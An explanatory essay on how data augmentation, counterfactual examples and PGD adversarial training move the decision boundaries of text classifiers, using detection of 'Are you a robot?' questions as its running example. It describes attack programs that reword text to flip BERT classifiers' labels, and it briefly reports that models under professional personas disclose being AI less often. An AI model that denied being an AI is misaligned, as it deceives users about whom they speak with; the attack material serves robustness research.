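# Adversarial Training, Data Augmentation and Decision Boundaries: Do They Make Text Models Robust to Rewording?

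## Decision boundaries, embeddings and what robustness means for text

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. It can classify a sentence correctly but misclassify a rewording that any reader would think means the same. Developers have two common remedies. One is data augmentation, in which they add altered copies of the training examples before training begins, using misspellings, reordered words or paraphrases. The other is adversarial training, in which they search around each example for the inputs with the highest loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier's output is) and train the classifier on those. Both methods move the line between the classes, but it is much less obvious whether they move it closer to where the meaning changes. The word "robust" tends to obscure the difference between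 moving the line and moving it to the right place.

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a chatbot that must recognise every way of asking "Are you a robot?", because people can phrase the question in a nearly unlimited number of ways ("Am I speaking with a person?", "Aren't you a chatbot?") and missing it could have legal consequences for the chatbot's designers. Under Utah Code's *Required disclosures* (2025), for instance, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request". The European Union's rule depends less on recognising the question, because chatbots there have had to identify themselves at first contact since August 2026, whether or not anyone asks, according to Mondaq's *Using AI In Your Business*.

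People ask whether they are talking to an AI in more ways than a developer would guess. For *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems respond to such questions, 784 people in 49 countries wrote or spoke 3,152 queries, and only 31% of these asked directly. Others were indirect, such as "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?" Even among direct written questions, the phrasing explained more of the variation in whether a chatbot disclosed that it was an AI (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). Those figures reflect both whether a chatbot recognizes the question and whether it answers honestly. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that models which readily acknowledge being AI under neutral instructions can do so much less often when assigned a profession. The running example here covers only recognition.

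In *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, Gros, Li and Yu (2021) built a training set for this task, with 2,720 utterances that ask about identity, 3,400 that do not, and 680 ambiguous ones. Many of the negatives are near misses, such as "do you like robots?" and "are you a doctor?". Without them, a classifier could score well by relying on the word "robot" or the phrase "are you a". BERT, a pretrained language model that they adapted to the task, labelled 95.5% of the test utterances correctly, but 89.5% of 370 more that new crowd workers wrote. It misclassified "r u an machine" with high confidence.

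Some of their labels are judgement calls. They count "Are you a nice person?" as a question about identity, "Are you a nice robot?" as ambiguous, and "Do you have feelings?" as neither, because "I am a machine" alone would not answer it. Their rubric covers more than 35 categories of utterance, and they grant that people could reasonably disagree with it. So the "true edge" of the class means the line that careful human labellers would draw, which is unclear in places.

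### From a sentence to a boundary

A neural network computes with numbers, so a sentence must first become a vector (a list of numbers), called its embedding. The function E maps a sentence s to its embedding E(s). Ideally, sentences with similar meanings have nearby embeddings. Nobody has a formula for similarity of meaning, so developers use a language model that has learned E from large amounts of text, and the distance between embeddings only approximately matches the difference in meaning.

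The classifier proper is a second and much smaller network, which takes the vector and returns one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit wins. In the experiments of Casadio and colleagues, the vector has 30 numbers and the network has a layer of 128 units followed by 2 outputs. After ordinary training on the robot data it labels 93.57% of the test sentences correctly. (They count the ambiguous utterances as questions about identity, to be on the safe side.)

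Let g(x) be the logit for "asks about identity" minus the logit for "does not", at the vector x. The classifier reports an identity question when g(x) is positive. The decision boundary is the set of vectors where the two logits are equal, so g(x) = 0. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of that boundary. For a linear classifier, with g(x) = w·x + b, the margin in straight-line distance is |g(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

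Multiplying both logits by ten makes the gap between them ten times larger and raises the classifier's apparent confidence, but the boundary doesn't move, and dividing by ‖w‖ keeps every margin the same. A confident classifier can therefore have a boundary very close to its training sentences.

### Two meanings of "tighter"

When people say that robust training gives a "tighter" boundary, they may mean either that the boundary lies farther from the training points or that it follows the true edge of the class more closely. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and a small sketch shows why they should be kept separate.

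Suppose that each embedding were a single number, so that every sentence had a position on a line. (The positions here are invented.) The training set has two identity questions, "Are you a robot?" at 2 and "Am I speaking with a person?" at 3, and one sentence of the other class, "Can you book me a table?", at 7. Any boundary between 3 and 7 classifies all three correctly. A boundary at 5 has the largest margin, since the nearest training sentences are 2 away. But suppose the true boundary is at 4, and no sentence above it asks about identity. "Do you like robots?" is at 4.5, so a classifier with its boundary at 5 wrongly labels it an identity question. A classifier with its boundary at 4 labels it correctly, although its margin is only 1.

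So a boundary can have a wider margin without a closer fit, and on this ruler, making the margin as wide as possible makes the fit somewhat worse. Margins are still useful, because with the boundary at 3.1, a typo that shifted "Am I speaking with a person?" by 0.2 would flip its label. But a wide margin keeps the label the same under small shifts in every direction, including those in which it should change.

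### Continuous, discrete and semantic robustness

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that language research took its notion of robustness from image research, where it fits better. They define three kinds of robustness.

The first kind uses an ε-ball, the set of all vectors within a small distance ε of an embedded text x. Its shape depends on how one measures distance. Straight-line distance gives a round ball. If distance means the largest difference along any single axis, the ball is a cube that extends ε from x along every axis, so it is also called an ε-cube. In 30 dimensions, the straight-line distance from x to a corner of that cube is about 5.5 times the distance to the middle of a face.

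A classifier f has *continuous robustness* at x when every vector in the ball keeps the label of x:

f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ in Ball_ε(x).

This condition holds if the margin of x, in the same measure of distance, is greater than ε, because the ball then contains no boundary point and every point in it has the same label. The condition does not depend on where the true edge of the class lies.

*Discrete robustness* keeps only those vectors in the ball that stand for actual text. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska embed each word separately, so a text of l words is a row of l word vectors, and the permitted changes are substitutions of words that lie close enough:

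f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ in E(V)^l ∩ Ball_ε(x), where V is the vocabulary.

Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, because the permitted substitutions are a subset of the ball, but discrete robustness does not imply continuous robustness. For example, suppose "robot" is at 0 on a line and "machine" is at 1, with no other word nearby, and the classifier is wrong only between 0.4 and 0.6. For ε = 1, the classifier is discretely robust at "robot" because it classifies both words correctly. It is not continuously robust there, because it misclassifies vectors between the two words that don't correspond to any word.

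Both definitions exclude most of the ways people rephrase. "Am I speaking with a person?" has two more words than "Are you a robot?", so word-for-word substitution can't turn one into the other. Both also assume that replacing a word with a nearby one doesn't change the label. Many embeddings position words by the contexts they occur in, so "good" and "bad", which occur in similar contexts, can end up close together. If "bad" lies within ε of "good", a classifier that satisfies either definition at "the movie was good" must classify "the movie was bad" as a favourable review. Similarly, in the robot data, "are you a doctor?" is one word away from "are you a robot?" but belongs to the other class.

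*Semantic robustness* drops the ball altogether. It starts from a linguistic rule R, such as "negate the sentence", which turns a text s into a set of new texts S′ that still belong to the task. Let p be the classifier's performance on the task, on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy, and let p′ be its performance on the new texts. The classifier is semantically robust for R and s, with tolerance τ, when

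the average of p′ over S′ ≥ p − τ.

If p is 0.90 and τ is 0.05, the average must stay at 0.85 or above. The score compares the classifier's prediction for each new text with that text's own correct label, which may differ from the original text's label. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define the correct label through an "Oracle", an idealised judge that is never wrong and rejects texts unrelated to the task. For example, negating "the movie was good" gives "the movie was not good", so a semantically robust classifier has to switch from favourable to unfavourable.

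Whether negation changes the label depends on the task. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is a question about identity with or without the "not", so Casadio and colleagues use negation as a harmless rewording in the robot data. They do not apply it to their second dataset, of medical queries, because negation makes the right label unclear, as in "no pain when straightening knee".

Semantic robustness is weaker than continuous and discrete robustness in one respect. Those two must hold for every point or substitution in the ball, while semantic robustness only requires the average to stay above a threshold, so it tolerates some failures. It also covers only the rule being tested, so a model that is robust to negation may still fail on sarcasm. If a chatbot's designers want it to miss no questions, a good average is not enough, and a perfect guarantee over a ball of mostly meaningless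 vectors may not be enough either.

### The embedding gap

The embedding function runs in one direction only. Every sentence has a vector, but most vectors belong to no sentence, and there is no general way to turn a point of the space back into words. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. (On images the difficulty hardly arises, since every point of the space is a valid picture, if perhaps a noisy one.)

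They drew an ε-cube around each of the 3,400 identity questions in the robot data and passed the cubes to a verifier, a program for proving that a network assigns the intended class to every point in a region. With ε = 0.005, the verifier succeeded for 88.67% of the cubes. They then generated 144,500 rewordings of the same questions by adding typos and making small changes to the words. Only 2,821 of these, about 2%, landed inside any cube. With ε = 0.05, the cubes contained 38% of the rewordings, but the verifier could not verify any of the cubes. The proofs for the small cubes are sound, but they cover almost none of the sentences people might write. These were also light edits, and a freer paraphrase would presumably land even farther from the original question.

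The term also covers cases where the embedding puts sentences with different meanings close together. For example, Casadio and colleagues had Vicuna, a language model, rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If both sentences fall inside one region, proving that the classifier gives the whole region one label also proves that it gets the second sentence wrong.

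Each mismatch weakens the link between margin and meaning. A classifier can gain margin in the empty space between sentences, and a wider margin can include misplaced sentences from the other class.

### Three explanations of why robust training helps

Earlier work had used robust training to raise the share of regions that can be verified. Casadio and colleagues say it was unclear which part of the training caused the increase, and they list three possible causes.

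The extra examples could be the reason. Robust training adds inputs beyond the original dataset, and these may simply determine the boundary more precisely. For example, a labelled "Do you like robots?" at 4.5 on the ruler would rule out a boundary at 5. If this is the full explanation, data augmentation should do about as well as adversarial training.

The benefit could instead come from the worst-case search, which means finding the inputs near each example that the classifier handles worst and pushing the boundary back there. If so, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual search method, should work about as well inside a plain ε-ball, with no linguistic information.

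The explanation could instead be knowledge of meaning. Unlike a ball of the same volume, a region drawn around a sentence and its rewordings, which Casadio and colleagues call a semantic subspace, reflects something about which directions in the space preserve meaning. If this knowledge explains the robustness, searching inside such regions should improve robustness more than searching inside plain balls, and more than augmentation with the same rewordings.

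These explanations are compatible. A search among rewordings also adds training points, so a fair test has to change one factor at a time.

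## How data augmentation moves the boundary

Data augmentation changes the training data and leaves the training procedure alone. Let S be the original training set and S′ the altered copies that a developer adds to it. Training then means choosing the classifier f that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(f(x), y), over every pair (x, y) in S ∪ S′,

where y is the label of x and ℓ is the loss. If S′ is empty, this is ordinary training.

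The sum has one term for each point and none for the space between points. An added copy therefore constrains the boundary only at the copy itself, which has to end up on the side of its label. On the ruler from the previous section, the identity questions were at 2 and 3 and the table booking at 7. Suppose a developer adds "Am I speaking to a real person?" at 3.2. The boundary can no longer fall between 3 and 3.2, but any position between 3.2 and 7 still gives no errors. (The same weights process every input, so a new point usually shifts the boundary in its neighbourhood too, but nothing in the loss requires this.)

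### How many copies a margin needs

How many copies would guarantee that the boundary keeps some distance from the original examples? Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, worked this out for a simplified case. The inputs are vectors of d numbers, and a flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly. Training returns some flat boundary that makes no errors on S ∪ S′, with no preference for wide margins. The guarantee has to hold for the worst boundary that training could return, so the quantity of interest is

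α(S, S′) = the smallest margin on S of any flat boundary that separates S ∪ S′.

Without augmentation, α is zero, because one can slide a flat boundary until it touches a training point without causing any errors.

Copies create a margin by surrounding the original. If a flat boundary has all the copies on one side, an original inside the cluster must be some distance from it. Enclosing a point takes two copies on a line, three in a plane and d + 1 in d dimensions. Rajput and colleagues prove that with fewer than d + 1 added points in total, α stays at zero. They also prove that d + 1 points can be enough for the widest possible margin, but placing them requires knowing the widest-margin boundary in advance. If the copies have to stay within a fixed distance of the originals, some datasets need at least one copy per original. In their example, one class lies along a parabola, so a flat boundary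 can touch any one point without touching the others.

Random noise is a more realistic way to make copies. If each copy lies at distance r from its original in a random direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

α ≤ r · √((2 ln|S′| + 2 ln(1/δ)) / d).

The number of copies |S′| appears inside a logarithm, so keeping α at a fixed fraction of r takes exponentially more copies as d grows. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of the boundary, so a copy that moves by r typically gets only about r/√d closer to it.

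The formula implies that for BERT's standard vectors of 768 numbers, the guaranteed margin is less than half of r at least 99% of the time with fewer than about 10³⁹ copies. The limit is much weaker for the 30-number vectors that Casadio and colleagues use, where a thousand copies could still give a margin of up to 0.88r.

Larger noise is more efficient. If r is several times the widest possible margin, then for n originals, a number of copies proportional to n·d² guarantees a constant fraction of that margin with high probability. But if r reaches a large enough multiple of √d times the widest margin, the copies of one class can surround points of the other, so that no flat boundary separates them. Noise of the efficient size also makes little sense for text. It moves a vector much farther than the distance to the other class, and a rewriting that large would seldom count as a rewording.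 Noise this large works only because most random directions are nearly parallel to the boundary.

Neural networks can have curved boundaries, which are harder to constrain. Rajput and colleagues therefore consider classifiers that give one label to all the space between nearby training points of the same class. With vectors of d numbers, some datasets then need about d + 1 copies of each original, and that many are enough if they are well placed and not too far from the originals. For the 6,800 utterances in the robot data, that is about 211,000 copies with 30-number vectors and 5.2 million with 768-number vectors.

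Casadio and colleagues generated more than 42 rewordings for each identity question, and 31 would be enough if they were well placed. Placing them is harder, because a developer can choose the direction of a noise vector but not where the embedding of a rewording lands. Typos and small edits probably shift a sentence's embedding in a few typical directions and leave the sentence unprotected in the others.

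These are worst-case results, and training does not search for the worst boundary, so real networks may do considerably better. The results also cover only the margin, not how closely the boundary fits the class.

### Ways of altering a text

The easiest way to make copies is to delete, insert or swap characters or words at random. These edits imitate typing errors and mostly stay close to the original wording. Synonym replacement changes the vocabulary but usually keeps the sentence structure. Back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back, can change both the words and their order. A language model can paraphrase even more freely, but a freer paraphrase is more likely to lose the original meaning, which makes the copied label wrong.

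*Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that changes text more than paraphrasing does. It finds the words that most influence a classifier's output, such as "stupid" and "worse" in a hostile review, and has a language model write a new sentence around them. The new sentence may differ in style and even in subject, but it should have the same label.

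Mixing works differently because it combines examples from different classes. One method joins two texts end to end, another shuffles the sentences of both together, and a third shuffles all the words. The new text's label is split between the classes in proportion to the number of words from each source. If the label is half one class and half the other, the loss is smallest where the classifier gives both classes equal probability, which is where g(x) = 0. Such an example trains the classifier to place its decision boundary at that point, which no label-preserving copy can do.

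The position of that point depends on word counts, however, not meaning. This is reasonable for sorting articles by topic, since a text can be half about surfing and half about machine learning, but it is a poor fit for the robot question. "Are you a robot? Can you book me a table?" has four words from an identity question and six from a booking request, so mixing would label it 40% identity question, even though a chatbot still has to recognise that it contains one.

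### Higher accuracy without more robustness

Harel-Canada and colleagues used these methods to compare alterations that preserve the label with alterations that change it in a known way. They call the label-changing alterations "sibylvariant". These include mixing and outright reversals, such as turning "I love pizza" into "I hate pizza".

They assembled 41 transformations and combined them into 11 training recipes, including one with no augmentation. They then trained BERT with each recipe on six datasets, three for topic classification and three for sentiment. Each dataset came in three sizes, with 10, 200 or 2,500 examples per class, and augmentation enlarged each size thirtyfold. In some of the mixing recipes, a program tracked which classes the model confused most often and generated more mixtures of those.

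The best label-changing recipe had the highest accuracy on the original test set in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and size. The gains were large only when data was scarce. On IMDb film reviews, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 79.7% with 10 examples per class, but only from 90.0% to 90.9% with 2,500. The comparison somewhat favours the label-changing recipes, because their figure is the best of seven and the label-preserving figure is the best of two. In a smaller experiment that tested one transformation at a time, inserting random characters raised accuracy by 3.55 points on average, as much as one of the adaptive mixing methods did.

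To test robustness, three attack programs were run against the models trained on 10 examples per class. These programs make small changes to a text's words or characters, meant to preserve the meaning, until the classifier's answer changes. Augmentation made the topic classifiers harder to attack. With the best label-changing recipe, the success rate of one program, TextFooler, fell from 69% to 60% on news articles and from 92% to 77% on encyclopedia entries.

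The sentiment classifiers became about 5 points more accurate on average but no more robust. On Yelp reviews, attacks by another program, DeepWordBug, succeeded 20% of the time against the model trained without augmentation and 39% against the one trained with label-changing augmentation. Across the sentiment models, accuracy and robustness had a correlation of −0.28. This correlation is weak, and each attack used only 100 inputs per model, so there is not enough evidence to conclude that augmentation makes sentiment models less robust.

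Harel-Canada and colleagues don't settle the cause, but the margin bounds suggest one. Augmenting ten examples from each of two classes thirtyfold gives about 600 points, fewer than the 769 that even a flat boundary needs in 768 dimensions. The bound doesn't strictly apply, because training also changes BERT's embeddings. Still, a few hundred points can easily improve the boundary where typical reviews lie while leaving it close to those reviews in directions that an attack program will find.

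### Pairs on both sides of the boundary

Editing an example as little as possible to reverse its label gives a much more informative pair. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to do this for 2,500 film reviews. The workers had to make a negative review positive, or the reverse, while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some replaced adjectives or changed "3 stars" to "8 stars", and others put praise in scare quotes to suggest sarcasm. Examples edited in this way are called counterfactually augmented data.

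A linear classifier shows why such pairs do something that label-preserving copies can't. Suppose x is an identity question with g(x) = w·x + b > 0, and a rewording moves its embedding by u. The rewording must also score above zero, so

g(x) + w·u > 0.

A classifier that ignores the change altogether, with w·u = 0, satisfies this. Now suppose that an edit z turns x into a sentence of the other class. The classifier then needs

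g(x) + w·z < 0,

and ignoring the edit is no longer an option. It has to respond to z strongly enough to cancel the whole of g(x). A classifier that relies on "are you a", for example, can't get both "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a doctor?" right. As Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, put it, label-preserving edits keep a model from being over-sensitive, and label-flipping edits make it less under-sensitive.

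A flipped pair also constrains the boundary from both sides, because the boundary has to pass between the two sentences. On the ruler, rewordings of the identity question at 3 and the booking at 7 would tend to cluster around those positions and leave most of the gap open. Adding "Do you like robots?" at 4.5 narrows the boundary's possible positions to between 3 and 4.5. The pair also limits the margin, because neither sentence can be farther from the boundary than from its partner. Flipped pairs can therefore make the boundary follow the class more closely while also narrowing the margin.

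Kaushik and colleagues compared 3,400 original reviews with an equally large set made of about 1,700 originals and their flipped versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for BERT and for a support vector machine, a simple linear classifier whose only input here is how often each word occurs in a text.

| Classifier and training data | Original IMDb reviews | Flipped IMDb reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
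|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, originals only | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| Linear, originals and flips | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, originals and flips | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

Trained without the pairs, the linear classifier did little better than guessing on flipped reviews. It had given weight to words such as "horror" and "romantic", which are associated with bad and good reviews respectively in the data but don't express an opinion. The editors left those words alone, so in the paired data they occur equally often under both labels and no longer help predict the label. Training on the pairs slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews.

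The gains on flipped reviews are the least surprising, because the same kind of editing produced the training and test examples. BERT could also tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, so the editing leaves traces that a model might exploit. The improvements on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence, since nobody edited those texts. Training on the pairs helped all five types of model tested on them, with one small exception.

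### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use similar edits for testing. Around a test example x they consider all inputs x′ within some small distance, together with their true labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}.

A contrast set is a sample of inputs from this neighbourhood, usually ones whose correct label differs from that of x. Experts in the task write the examples and judge what counts as a small change, so nobody has to define d as a formula. They do this without consulting a model, so that the set doesn't concentrate on one model's peculiarities. A classifier is consistent on a set only if it labels the original and every other example correctly. Adversarial examples are almost the reverse, because the model's answer changes while the correct label stays the same.

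Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and in every case a strong model did worse on the edited examples than on the originals. For IMDb, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and it got every example right in 77.8% of the sets. People scored about 94% on both versions, so the edited reviews weren't simply harder.

A program for analysing grammar did far worse. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" modifies "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it modifies "demanded". The program got every version right in only 17.3% of contrast sets, although it scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark. Contrast sets can reveal errors in a decision boundary but can't rule them out, because nobody can label every input near an example.

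### Why flipped pairs sometimes fail to help

The gains for sentiment did not carry over to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used 8,300 sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues had built for this task, made up of 1,700 originals and their edited versions. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, separately on this set, on the 1,700 originals alone, and on 8,300 ordinary pairs from the same source, then tested each version on a collection with more varied kinds of text.

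Adding the edited examples to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but training on 8,300 ordinary examples worked just as well. Huang and colleagues note that minimal edits reuse most of the original wording, and the augmented set had only about 70% as many distinct short phrases as the ordinary one. They also cite Khashabi and colleagues, who found little benefit for reading comprehension when dataset size and cost were equal. On this evidence, the edited examples helped as extra training data, and placing them across the decision boundary had no measurable benefit.

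Kaushik and colleagues had found a large gain on the same task, but they tested on edited sentence pairs. With equal amounts of training data, BERT classified 67.1% of those pairs correctly after training on the augmented set and 55.4% after training on the original set. The two results are compatible if the edits teach a model to handle similar edits but little else.

Joshi and He explain how that could happen. In their mathematical model, each input has robust features, which keep the same relation to the label in every dataset, and spurious features, whose relation to the label can change between datasets. If an editor flips the label by changing all the robust features, the spurious ones occur equally often with both labels, and a linear model trained on enough such data gives them no weight. But if the editor changes only some of the robust features, the unedited ones also occur equally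 often with both labels, so the model gives them no weight either and can perform worse than it would without augmentation.

This problem would arise in the robot data if an editor always flipped a question's label by replacing "robot". "Are you a robot?" would become "Are you a doctor?", and the classifier could learn to use only the noun. It would then not learn to separate "Are you a robot?" from "Do you like robots?", which both mention robots and differ only in the other words.

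Joshi and He found the same pattern in real data. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 inference examples, half of them flips made only by inserting words. Compared with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples, it did better on new insertions (79.3% against 74.9%) but worse on flips made by adding or removing a negation (55.0% against 69.3%). Including more kinds of edit, with the total still at 1,400, raised accuracy on a different dataset. The advantage over ordinary examples disappeared above about 2,000 training examples, presumably because that many ordinary examples cover more ways of changing the label than the editors had thought of.

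Minimal edits can also reinforce shortcuts. The crowd workers often produced contradictions by adding a word such as "not", which strengthened the original data's existing association between negation and contradiction. On a test set of examples that contain a negation word but no contradiction, models trained on the edited examples scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary examples.

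Automatic generation could supply more varied edits, and more cheaply. Gardner and colleagues doubted that it would work for flips, because a program that can move a sentence across the true boundary must already be able to do the task. For sentiment, language models have made this less of an obstacle. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) steered a language model towards the opposite sentiment and allowed larger changes than a minimal edit. Training on the resulting texts improved sentiment classification on both the original kind of text and other kinds, and in some settings it worked better than training on flips written by people.

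Adding more generated flips does not always improve accuracy. In experiments with *CREST* (2023), which generates counterfactual examples automatically, adding flips equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every outside dataset and helped more than adding human-written ones. At 85%, accuracy on these datasets had begun to fall, though it rose again when the flips covered the whole training set. Both experiments predate most of the language models that a developer would now use to write flips. A newer model may write more varied flips, but if it also assigns the labels, the classifier will learn its mistakes about where the true edge lies.

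## How adversarial training moves the boundary

Data augmentation constrains the boundary only where somebody happened to place a copy. Adversarial training looks for the place where a constraint is most needed, and it looks again whenever the classifier has changed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Let θ be the classifier's weights, and let Δ be the set of changes that the search may make to an input, such as all those that keep it inside an ε-cube. Training then means choosing θ to minimise

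the average over (x, y) of [ max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ ].

The inner maximization attacks the current classifier, and the outer minimization trains the classifier against that attack. If Δ contains only the zero change, this is ordinary training. A low enough maximum loss would guarantee the right label for every change in Δ, because no change in Δ gives a higher loss. But computing the maximum exactly is rarely practical for a neural network, so developers approximate it with PGD.

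### PGD step by step

For one training example x with label y, and an ε-cube as the region, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point inside the cube.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each coordinate whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Keep only the signs, and move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
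3. Project the result back into the cube. Any coordinate that has gone beyond xᵢ − ε or xᵢ + ε returns to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the loss at the final point, using the original label y, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ℓ) ),

where Π is the projection. Using only the signs makes sense in a cube, because each coordinate has its own allowance of ε and using up one leaves the others intact. (Semantic PGD keeps this procedure but changes the region.)

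On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each step needs its own pass through the network, so each weight update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Step 5 reduces the loss at the current worst point, but changing the weights also changes where the worst point is, so the loss might rise somewhere else in the cube. Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for the networks people use, but in practice the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

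To check whether PGD finds the worst point, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points, but the losses there were very similar, with no outliers. An isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist, though gradient-based searches would be unlikely to find it. When they trained with a weaker search, a single large gradient step, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples that this step produces but had no robustness to PGD.

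### The linear case

A linear classifier needs no search, because a formula gives the worst point. Write the label y as +1 or −1, so that the score y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. Moving coordinate i by δᵢ changes the score by y·wᵢ·δᵢ. The most harmful move inside the cube uses the whole allowance in the wrong direction, which costs ε|wᵢ|. Adding this up over the coordinates gives

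worst-case score = y(w·x + b) − ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

If w = (3, −1), b = 0, x = (1, 1) and y = +1, the score at x is 3 − 1 = 2 and the absolute weights add up to 4. With ε = 0.3, the worst point is (0.7, 1.3), where the score is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the classifier is right throughout the cube. With ε = 0.6, the worst point is (0.4, 1.6), where the score is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the boundary cuts through the cube. The worst score reaches zero at ε = 2/4 = 0.5, which is the margin of x when distance is the largest change in any coordinate.

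A single update shows the effect on the boundary. With the common loss ln(1 + e^(−score)), a learning rate of 1 and b fixed at 0, an ordinary update at (1, 1) changes the weights to about (3.12, −0.88) and the margin from 0.5 to 0.56. An adversarial update at (0.7, 1.3) changes the weights to about (3.22, −0.60) and the margin to 0.69. The adversarial update is larger because the loss is higher at the worst point. It also changes the first weight less than the second, which was pulling the score towards the wrong answer.

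### One point for a whole region

Rajput and colleagues showed that augmentation in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 added points to guarantee any margin, even for a flat boundary. Adversarial training can use just one added point per example at a time. If a linear classifier is correct at the worst corner of an ε-cube around an example, it is correct throughout the cube, even though a cube in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners.

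That corner is the worst one only for the current weights. If the weights in the example changed from (3, −1) to (3, 1), the worst point for ε = 0.3 would move from (0.7, 1.3) to (0.7, 0.7), and a stored copy of the old point would no longer protect the cube. PGD therefore has to search again whenever the weights change, whereas an augmented copy stays fixed throughout training. With a neural network, the search may also miss the worst point, and training on the point it does find may then leave part of the region unprotected.

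On the ruler from the earlier sections, the identity questions are at 2 and 3 and the table booking is at 7. Adversarial training with ε = 1 requires the right label up to 4 and from 6 onwards, so the boundary must lie between 4 and 6. With ε = 2, it must be at 5, the position of the widest-margin boundary, which mislabels "Do you like robots?" at 4.5. The search moves the boundary away from the training points without any information about where the meaning changes.

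Adding "Do you like robots?" to the training set with its correct label would create a different problem. It is only 1.5 away from the identity question at 3, so with ε = 1 their regions overlap between 3.5 and 4. Because the two questions have different labels, no classifier can label every point in both regions correctly.

Even when the regions don't overlap, separating them may take a more complicated boundary than separating the points. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch in which a straight line separates two sets of points but cuts through the squares around them. In their experiments, small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every input to the same class when trained against PGD, while larger networks learned under both kinds of training.

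### Distance to the boundary in image classifiers

The most detailed measurements of how adversarial training changes a decision boundary come from image classifiers. These findings may apply only partly to text, because images have hardly any embedding gap.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that would make the network wrong, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 perpendicular directions. They tested ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy, in percent, after a change of a given straight-line length, with pixel values from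 0 to 1.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 95.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 90.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 79.9 | 10.5 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 65.4 | 0 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 36.3 | 0 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 17.3 |

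Adversarial training, which here used changes of up to 0.5, moved the boundary several times farther away. A change of 0.5 was enough to make the ordinary network wrong in all of the first ten directions, and when Paiton and colleagues sampled random directions between the 50 they had found, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly. These measurements don't fit a boundary that is mostly distant, with a few spikes reaching towards each image.

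The type of training affected the distance to the decision boundary far more than the architecture did. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70 had nearly the same distances after ordinary training. After adversarial training, the larger network's boundary was somewhat farther away, but that difference was small compared with the difference between the two kinds of training.

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the margin during training, estimating it after every pass through the data for 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. They used DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear near the current point, steps to the boundary of that linear version, and repeats until the label changes. The distance DeepFool finds is an upper limit on the margin, because a shorter path to the boundary might exist.

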